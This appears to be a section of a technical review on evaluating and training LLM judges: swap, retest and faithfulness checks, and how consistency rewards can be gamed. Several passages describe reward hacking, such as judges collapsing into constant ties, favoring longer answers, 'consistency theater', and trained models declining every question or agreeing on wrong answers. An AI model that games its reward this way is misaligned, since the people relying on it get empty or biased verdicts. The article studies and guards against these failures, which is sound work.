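Cases that pass such checks can help distinguish good judges from bad ones. Across eleven judges, the share of faithfulness tests passed had a rank correlation of 0.85 with performance on human labels. The correlation was only 0.10 for cases generated by the harness from Dev and colleagues, because good and bad judges passed similar shares of them.

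Testing a judge on both repaired and planted faults shows whether it tends to approve or reject. Dev and colleagues edited records of AI agents at work, making some violate a safety rule and others comply with it. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 94% of the compliant records and 69% of the violating ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 75% of the compliant records and 88% of the violating ones. A judge that approved everything would have scored 100% on the compliant records and 0% on the violating ones. There were only 16 records of each kind, and people had to correct 14 of the violating ones before use.

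Removing or changing a requirement in the question can alter the right verdict even though both answers stay the same. If the user asks for a boiled egg with a hard yolk instead of a runny one, the answer that recommends twelve minutes should beat the one that recommends six. The test works only if the requirement decides the comparison. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) shows that a rubric may not determine a winner when each answer is better on a different criterion and the rubric doesn't say how to weigh them. The two answers should therefore be about equal in every other respect.

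A changed verdict alone does not show that the judge understood the new requirements. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), removing the grading regulations from the prompt raised GPT-5.4 Pro's average mark for Thai bar exam essays by 0.87. The judge had evidently been using the regulations, but there is no evidence that the marks should have risen. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) addresses this problem by adding explanations of unfamiliar terms to user requests, counting how many verdicts change, and checking whether the judge's performance also improves.

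Computer programs can provide the most reliable test cases. An evaluator can change one line of a correct program, run both versions on every permitted input, and keep the pair only if their outputs differ, as in the coding problems of the dark current study. This requires no human judgment, but the program must accept few enough inputs to try them all. The instructions must also make correctness the deciding criterion, because a faulty program may still be shorter or easier to read. Success on small programs is weak evidence of how a judge would handle advice or essays.

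### How a judge could pass by spotting the edit

A judge can reject the faulty version of an answer without recognizing the fault. The edit that introduces the fault may also leave an awkward sentence or change the style or length, and a judge that penalizes those traces will appear sensitive to errors. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* examined one data set in which the labels followed from how the answers were generated. Rules that used only the answers' surface form picked the preferred answer in 99.6% of pairs.

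Harmless edits are a safeguard if they leave the same traces as meaningful ones, because a judge that reacts to the traces will then have a low S. The traces often differ, however. In FBI, GPT-4 Turbo planted the faults but Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the harmless paraphrases, so style could have helped a judge tell them apart. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, the surviving harmless edits rearranged or reworded claims, while some of the meaningful ones deleted words. Sentence length is unlikely to explain that paper's results, since its correlation with grades was at most 0.11, but other traces might.

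An evaluator can reduce the problem by having the same model write the harmful and harmless edits, with similar changes in length. Planting faults in some answers and repairing them in others ensures that the edited answer isn't always the worse one. Changing the question instead is safer still, because the answers then contain no edits to spot. Finally, the evaluator can test the finished cases with a rule that uses only length and punctuation, which should do no better than chance.

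### The order in which to run the checks

The following plan uses 200 ordinary items (pairs for a pairwise judge, single answers for a pointwise one) and 100 other answers, each with a harmless rewrite and a damaged copy.

| Check, in order | Pairwise calls | Pointwise calls |
|---|---|---|
| Run empty judges through the scoring program | 0 | 0 |
| Judge the 200 ordinary items and count the verdicts | 200 | 200 |
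| Reverse the order of the 200 pairs | 200 | None |
| Judge the 100 originals against their damaged copies | 200 | 200 |
| Judge the 100 originals against their harmless rewrites | 200 | 100 |
| Repeat the 200 ordinary items in their first order | 200 | 200 |
| Compare three answers to each of 50 questions | 300 | None |
| Total | 1,300 | 700 |

The pairwise figures for the copies, the rewrites and the three-answer comparisons include both orders. A pointwise judge has already scored the originals before the harmless-rewrite check, so that check needs only 100 new calls.

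Counting how often each verdict appears is an early step because it needs no extra calls to the judge and can expose faults in the software as well as in the judge. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a run with 190 verdicts of CORRECT and none of INCORRECT. The program that read the verdicts searched for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". A retest alone would have made the judge look consistent, because the program would have read either verdict as CORRECT.

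The repeat test comes late because every constant judge passes it. It is mainly useful when a judge does badly on the swap test, because it separates random changes from a preference for one slot. The transitivity test comes last because it takes the most resources and overlaps heavily with the swap test.

If the prompt forbids ties, a pairwise judge can't give the right verdict on an original and its harmless rewrite, which is a tie. The evaluator should instead have the judge compare the rewrite with the damaged copy, and check that the rewrite wins. If a pointwise judge uses a fine scale, a cutoff means that not every one-point change in score counts as a changed verdict.

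| Likely diagnosis | Ordinary items | Damaged copies | Harmless rewrites | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty ties | Many ties in both orders | Mostly ties with the original | Ties | Same verdict |
| Slot preference | Reversals mostly favor one slot | Right in one order, wrong in the other | The same slot keeps winning | Same verdict |
| Middling scores | A few scores cover nearly everything | Same score as the original | Same score | Same score |
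| Random verdicts | Reversals favor both slots | Often wrong in either order | Winners vary | Verdict often changes |
| Reaction to any edit | No clear warning | Loses to the original | Also loses to the original | Same verdict |
| Usable judge | Reversals are few or confined to close pairs | Loses to the original in both orders | Ties, or nearly the same score | Mostly the same |

Testing the judge on damaged copies resolves most of the difficult cases. If a judge ties on many ordinary pairs but reliably rejects damaged copies, the ordinary answers may be close in quality. A judge that ties on both is missing real differences or has instructions to ignore them. The damage should vary in severity, because a judge that notices only gross errors is little use for comparing good answers. A hundred cases give only a rough estimate. If the judge prefers the original in both orders on 80 of them,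 the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 71% to 87%.

A provider's update can change a judge's behavior, so the evaluator should rerun the same cases on each new version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends doing this before the new version scores anything important. If the new version can no longer tell the answers apart, the evaluator should not use it. If it ranks them differently, the evaluator should rescore the old results. The evaluator should adjust the new scores to match the old ones only if all the scores have shifted together.

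## Training judges for consistency without rewarding empty verdicts

If a judge can raise its consistency score by declaring ties, the score does more harm as a training reward than as a test. Training shifts the judge toward whatever raises its reward, and declaring ties may be the easiest way to do that.

### What four judges earn under different rewards

Suppose the prompt allows ties, every pair has a better answer, and the developer shows each pair in both orders. One judge always declares a tie, and another always picks the answer shown first. A third, honest judge reads the answers and never declares a tie. It picks the same winner in both orders on 80% of pairs and is right on 90% of those, or 72% of all pairs. A fourth judge always picks the longer answer, which is the better one on 60% of pairs. The table shows the average reward per pair.

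| Judge | Verdicts match | Match and name a winner | Both correct | Each order scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a tie | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first slot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Always the longer answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Rewarding matching verdicts gives the highest possible reward to a judge that always declares a tie, and also to one that always picks the longer answer. Not every judge trained this way would drift into ties, because the reward favors verdicts that the judge already gives often. Take a close pair on which a judge ties 40% of the time and picks each answer 30% of the time, whatever the order. A tie in one order then has a 40% chance of matching the verdict in the other, while a win for either answer has a 30% chance. Training makes ties more common, which further increases their chance of matching.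 If the judge starts with 10% ties and picks each answer 45% of the time, training makes ties rarer. For a judge that picks the two answers equally often, training increases the tie rate if it starts above one third and reduces it if it starts below.

A slot preference lowers that threshold, so a reward meant to remove position bias can replace it with ties. Suppose a judge picks the first slot 60% of the time, picks the second 10% of the time, and ties the other 30%. When the answers are swapped, a win for the first slot matches the new verdict only 10% of the time, while a tie matches 30% of the time. If training follows the expected reward, the preference for the first slot fades, but ties become more common than wins for either slot before the two slots even out.

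Rewarding a judge only when its verdicts match and name a winner removes the incentive to tie, but the longer-answer judge still gets more reward than the honest one. The honest judge loses reward on the fifth of pairs where it reverses itself, and it could recover all of that reward by applying any fixed rule to those pairs. Like forced verdicts, this reward fails on clone pairs, where a deterministic judge that names a winner gets nothing and a coin flip gets 0.5. A developer should leave clone pairs out or reward a tie on them.

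The honest judge gets more reward than the longer-answer judge only when training uses gold labels. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) says the dominant training method gives a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the gold label and 0 otherwise, and that the possible verdicts may include a tie. If a share g of the labels are ties, the always-tie judge averages a reward of g. An honest judge that never tied would average 0.72(1 − g), which is less than g once ties exceed 42% of the labels. In the English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues used, 53% of the labels are ties, so the always-tie judge would average 0.53 and the honest judge 0.34. Tied labels are not a fault in the data, since the honest judge could also learn to tie on those pairs, but a developer should know how much reward they give to a judge that reads nothing.

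Requiring correct verdicts in both orders also matters. If each order is rewarded separately, a judge that always picks the first answer gets 0.50, because the better answer comes first half the time.

Pointwise judges have a similar problem if the reward penalizes variance between runs. The penalty ranks the three pointwise judges compared earlier in exactly the wrong order, with the one that always gives 3 first and the informative one last. Rewarding the judge for scoring the better of two answers higher avoids this, because equal scores get no reward.

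### Why a collapsed judge stays collapsed

Many judges are trained with GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group of sampled verdicts. If all 32 verdicts in a group are ties, and each earns a reward of 1 for matching the verdict given when the responses are swapped, then every advantage is zero and the reward provides no gradient to move the judge away from ties.

Occasional exceptions push the judge further toward ties. If one of the 32 verdicts names a winner, it earns 0 while the ties earn 1. Its advantage is −5.57, compared with +0.18 for each tie, so training makes naming a winner less likely.

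Switching to a better reward after the collapse may not help. If the new reward is for correct verdicts on pairs without tied labels, all 32 ties in a group get 0, so the advantages are zero again. If the judge still names a winner once in 1,000 verdicts, about 97% of groups contain only ties and provide no training signal. In the remaining groups, a lone correct verdict would get an advantage of +5.57, so recovery is possible but slow.

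GRPO usually also penalizes the judge for moving too far from the original model, and this penalty pulls the judge back even when the advantages are zero. The penalty's weight varies widely. It is 0.0001 in one of the judges described below and 0.2 in an experiment on abstention, where some models still collapsed.

A developer can detect the problem by tracking the share of groups in which every reward is the same. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) calls this the group-level reward uniformity rate and uses it to assess a judge that supplies rewards to another model. The measure works equally well when the judge is the model in training. A group can also be uniform because the judge got every verdict right, so the developer also needs to look at the verdicts.

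### J1: paying for two correct verdicts

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested a reward for judging a pair of answers correctly in both orders. They trained Llama models with GRPO on 22,000 pairs built so that the better answer was known. The worse answer responded to a distorted version of the user's request in the 17,000 chat pairs and reached the wrong result in the 5,000 math pairs.

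They compared several ways of training the 8-billion-parameter model. PPE Correctness, like JudgeBench, contains pairs with objectively correct labels.

| Training | Right in both orders, PPE | Reversed, PPE | Right in both orders, JudgeBench | Reversed, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| One random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Both orders, scored separately | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
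| Paid only when both orders are right | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

The stricter reward had the best results in this table, but it is a variant. The scores Whitehouse and colleagues report for their main models match the version that scores each order separately.

The stricter reward also made the judge more consistent on PPE without making it more accurate. Accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%. Reversals fell by 8.1 percentage points, but the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders rose by only 4.8 points. The share it got wrong in both orders rose by the other 3.3. The judge received no reward for being wrong in both orders, so this increase is probably a side effect of learning to ignore position on pairs it could not judge correctly.

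Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs, paying it only when it scored the better answer higher. They report how often its scores tied:

| 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge | Better answer scored higher | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, before training | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| PPE, after training | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| JudgeBench, before training | 46.3% | 26.9% |
| JudgeBench, after training | 57.7% | 8.0% |

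This shows that a reward can reduce indecision, but most of the apparent gain in accuracy comes from fewer ties. If each tie counts as half a correct verdict, as a coin flip would on average, accuracy rises from 55.5% to 58.5% on PPE and from 59.8% to 61.7% on JudgeBench. When the judge gave the two responses different scores on JudgeBench, it was right 63% of the time both before and after training.

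Averaging the scores from several runs reduced ties further, as it did for GPT-5. The larger pointwise judge, with 70 billion parameters, still tied on 13.7% of PPE pairs and 16.6% of JudgeBench pairs, so greater size did not eliminate ties.

### J4R: comparing verdicts across both orders

Scoring each answer order separately can leave an always-first judge with no training signal. Suppose GRPO samples 16 verdicts for each order and treats each order as its own group. All 16 verdicts are right when the better answer comes first, and all 16 are wrong when it comes second. Every reward equals its group's average, so all the advantages are zero.

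Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, avoid this by also comparing rewards across the two orders. For a verdict with reward R, the advantage is

A = (R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of its order) / (standard deviation of its order).

For the always-first judge, the second term contributes nothing, but the first is +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one, so training now discourages picking the first slot when the worse answer is there. Pooling would not help with an always-tie judge, because all 32 of its rewards would be zero, but such a judge cannot arise in J4R because the prompt omits the tie option.

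Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to logic and math questions. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, plus 0.5 if the output had the right format or minus 0.5 if it didn't. The table compares their method with several alternatives on JudgeBench.

| Training | Right in both orders | Swap consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% |
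| Imitating a larger model's judgments | 42.9% | 62.9% |
| GRPO, one order per pair, labels balanced | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% |
| Pooled term only | 49.1% | 69.4% |
| Both terms | 56.9% | 81.1% |

Showing both orders as separate examples improved consistency by 4.3 points over balanced labels but did not improve accuracy. The pooled term had almost no effect by itself, so the gain depends on combining it with the comparison within each order.

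As in J1, some of the added consistency comes from pairs the judge gets wrong in both orders. Training raised swap consistency by 12.3 points and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by 7.7, so the share judged consistently wrong grew by 4.6 points. On a second benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from 1,483 harder reasoning questions, consistency rose by 11.9 points and the share judged correctly in both orders by 7.4.

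The gains also did not carry over to every kind of judging. On a test of helpful and harmless chat answers, the judge's score fell from 83.3 to 77.8. A judge trained for consistency on questions with checkable answers needs separate testing on open-ended questions before it compares answers to them.

### MJ1: forbidding equal scores

Some developers rule out ties in the output format. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a judge to score pairs of answers that combine text and images. The judge describes the images, lists the claims in each answer, checks the claims against its descriptions, and then must give the two answers different scores from 1 to 10.

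To test consistency, the training program swaps the answers and the judge's notes about them, deletes the evaluation and scores, and has the judge write new ones. The reward has three parts: up to 0.2 for format, 1 for preferring the correct answer, and 1 if the judge still prefers the same answer after the swap.

The last part doesn't require either verdict to be correct. A judge with perfect formatting earns 1.2 for a wrong but stable verdict, the same as for a correct verdict that reverses. Under this reward, the honest judge from the first table would earn 0.2 + 0.82 + 0.80 = 1.82, and the judge that picks the longer answer would earn 0.2 + 0.60 + 1.00 = 1.80. Adding consistency to correctness leaves a gap of only 0.02 between them, whereas requiring correct verdicts in both orders gives 0.72 and 0.60.

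Before this reward, the judge picked the first answer about twice as often as the second, although the labels were balanced. Afterwards, it picked the two nearly equally often. The judge no longer favored one position overall, but a judge that flipped a coin would also pick both equally often. Accuracy on the main benchmark was 58.5% for the original model and 77.0% for the trained judge. That increase reflects all the changes together, including the new format and an earlier round of training on worked examples. Kumar and colleagues did not run a version without the consistency reward.

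They acknowledge that a judge could learn "consistency theater", meaning reasoning that survives the swap without depending on the images. One of their experiments on the untrained model suggests how. The model judged most consistently with the correct images, less consistently with a blank gray square, and least consistently with images from other questions.

### FairJudge: paying for ties that match the reference

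A developer who wants the judge to declare deserved ties cannot simply remove the option. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, keep it and pay for ties only when the reference scores of the two answers are equal. They aim to make a judge's pointwise scores agree with its pairwise verdicts. Their "consistency reward", however, never compares two outputs of the judge. It pays 2 points for a pairwise verdict that fits the reference scores and nothing otherwise. For a pointwise score s and a reference score g, the reward is

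max(0, 2 − |g − s|).

Ties make up 3.9% of the sampled training data, so a judge that always ties would earn only about 4% of the possible pairwise reward if the final stage kept that mix. A judge that always gives the same score earns much more of the pointwise reward. If the reference scores are 7, 8 and 9 in equal numbers, a judge that always gives 8 earns an average of 1.33 out of 2 points.

Agreement between the two formats was 60.6% for the original model and 65.5% for the trained judge. Yang and colleagues do not report this agreement for a judge trained without the last of the three stages, which used the reward. Leaving out that stage lowered agreement with the reference verdicts on their own benchmark from 71.5% to 68.9%.

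The paper reports no tie rate, but another result suggests that the reward taught the judge to call ties when they were correct. Recall is the share of reference verdicts of each kind that the judge matches, and the paper's figure is an equally weighted average over A, B and tie. The last stage raised this average from 57.4% to 66.9%, a much larger gain than in overall agreement. A large gain on a rare verdict would produce this pattern. If ties are as common in the benchmark as in the training data, recall on ties rose by about 25 percentage points in the last stage.

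All four projects obtained their reference verdicts from correct answers, constructed pairs or existing scores, so none of them shows what happens when a developer rewards a judge for consistency alone. A limited literature search found no experiment in which a judge collapsed into ties under such a reward. The reasons to expect this collapse come from the reward arithmetic and from related methods that had to deal with the same kind of degenerate solution.

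### How label-free methods rule out empty answers

The clearest precedent is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read from a language model's internal state whether a statement is true. For each question, the probe sees one version answered "yes" and another answered "no", and gives each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. The method has no labels, so it minimizes

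L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one version should be true. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything fully satisfies this requirement, so the second term penalizes low confidence.

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
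| Contradicts itself | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Confident and right, when the answer is yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Confident and wrong, when the answer is yes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Certain that every answer is yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that answers 0.5 to everything is like a judge that always declares a tie, and the confidence term discourages it in the same way as giving a judge no reward for ties. The term doesn't stop a probe that always says yes, which has the lowest possible loss. To deal with this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average internal state of the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for the "no" versions. This removes the most obvious trace of which ending the probe is reading. The swap test similarly gives no reward to a judge that always picks the first answer.

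Neither remedy gives the probe any information about which answers are correct, so a probe that is wrong about every question has the same loss as one that is right about every question. Similarly, a judge rewarded for giving matching verdicts that pick a winner earns the full reward even if it always prefers the worse answer.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. Giving every example the same label would make prediction trivial, so the method also penalizes logical contradictions. For instance, it penalizes labeling both "X is better than Y" and "Y is better than X" as true.

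A consistency rule that only forbids a judge from calling both statements true allows it to call both false on every pair, which amounts to declaring a tie. If ties are not allowed, the rule must require the judge to call exactly one statement true. Even then, labels that always favor the longer answer contain no contradictions and are easy to predict.

Penalizing random guesses also fails to prevent empty verdicts. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) rewards a model for consistent answers to related spatial questions. It samples K answers to each of two versions of a question and pairs them to produce the fewest matches. For a model that guesses between two options, the expected reward falls from 1/2 under random pairing to about 1/√(πK), or 0.14 when K = 16. If a developer applied this method to a judge's verdicts on the same responses shown in two orders, a judge that always declares a tie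 would still get the full reward, because its verdicts match under every pairing.

### Majority votes as rewards

Another label-free approach rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. *JURY-RL* (2026) classifies this as single-view agreement, because all the answers come from the same prompt. Applied to a judge, this approach rewards retest consistency, which the judge can achieve by always giving the same verdict.

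Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested such rewards on math problems in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* Accuracy rose at first, but with prolonged training the models learned to agree on wrong answers, which still earned the reward, and their performance collapsed.

Using other models' votes may delay this, but the evidence is mixed. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a small model trained on its own majority answers gained 1.5 points on the math benchmark MATH-500. It gained 4.5 points when several different models supplied the consensus, and 5.5 with gold labels. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from its own majority answers (9.0 points) than from the consensus (8.5). For judges, a consensus helps only if the panel members have different biases, because a panel whose members all prefer longer answers will agree on those answers.

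### When declining to answer pays too well

The closest experimental example of a collapse comes from models that answer trivia questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". With one set of questions and a standard answer key, four of six training runs of a Qwen model ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question.

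The answer key caused part of the problem, because it marked 37% to 39% of correct answers on those questions as wrong, often because of their wording. If a model is right 60% of the time and the key rejects 38% of its correct answers, answering scores 0.37 on average, less than the 0.5 for declining to answer.

A judge that earns 0.5 for every tie could also have an incentive to declare ties instead of choosing a winner. If its verdicts in the two orders are independent and each is right 70% of the time, it is right in both orders on 49% of pairs. With a reward of 1 only when both verdicts are right, choosing a winner earns 0.49 on average, slightly less than declaring a tie. A developer who wants to reward ties without labels should therefore compare the reward for a tie with what the judge can earn by choosing.

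The collapsed models had also lost some of their ability. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", those models answered only 4% of new questions correctly, while the untrained model answered 26%. Removing the tie option from a collapsed judge might not restore its earlier judgment either. In other runs, where models refused only certain kinds of question, blocking the phrase recovered most of the answers.

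### Fixing the target before training

In the same study, training with a label-free reward did not collapse in any of 18 runs. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, training rewarded that answer. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know". The models earned about as much true reward on new questions as those trained with the answer key.

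Freezing the target may explain why this worked better than a majority vote that changes during training, since a model cannot make a frozen target easier by changing its own answers. Answering "I don't know" also earns full reward only on questions where the untrained model's answers were divided, so a model that declines every question loses reward on the others.

A developer could adapt this to judges by sampling 16 verdicts on each pair in each order before training. If at least 20 of the 32 verdicts named the same answer, the trained judge would earn a reward only for choosing that answer in both orders. Otherwise, it would earn a reward only for a tie. A judge that always picks the first answer would split its votes evenly and make every target a tie, so the developer should first check that the original judge can tell many of the pairs apart. The method would also preserve any stable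 preference for longer answers. It would still need some labels to set the cutoff, because the right cutoff depends on how overconfident the original model is. For one model and set of questions, training with a cutoff of 20 scored 3.4 points lower than training with the answer key, and a cutoff of 27 closed the gap.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, studied judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer breaks any of 57 rules and can reply yes, no or unsure. The judges often found a violation when they saw one rule at a time but none when they saw the full set. Liao and colleagues combined the untrained judge's verdicts on the separate rules into a frozen target, then trained the judge's overall verdict to match it. This substantially reduced the inconsistency.

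If both the judge's verdict and its target could change during training, the judge could become perfectly consistent by replying "unsure" to every question. Freezing the target prevents this, but training can still favor a constant verdict if most targets are the same. If the original judge found a violation of each rule in 5% of cases, independently, it would find at least one violation among 57 rules in 95% of cases. A judge that always reported a violation would then match 95% of the targets. Real violations are not independent, so the true share could be quite different, but a developer can measure it before training.

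Liao and colleagues also found that judges agreed almost perfectly with themselves when they gave the separate verdicts and the overall verdict in a single response, but contradicted verdicts they had given in separate responses. A consistency reward should therefore compare separate runs, because a judge can easily make one response agree with itself.

### What to check during training

Average scores can hide a judge that has stopped deciding on one kind of question. In the trivia experiments, the training set had 750 questions, including 12 about the capitals of former states that a Llama model answered correctly. Yue and Vance changed only whether the grader accepted those 12 answers, which raised the model's refusal rate on new questions about such capitals from 5% to 90%. Its overall abstention rate stayed between 6% and 8%. A judge could learn to tie on all medical questions, for example,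 without much change in its overall tie rate, so a developer should break down ties by subject and difficulty.

Regular sensitivity tests on pairs held out of training would show whether the judge still recognizes damaged answers. The developer should use those results, as well as consistency, to choose which version of the judge to keep. The developer should also save earlier versions, because going back to one from before a collapse is easier than training the judge out of it.
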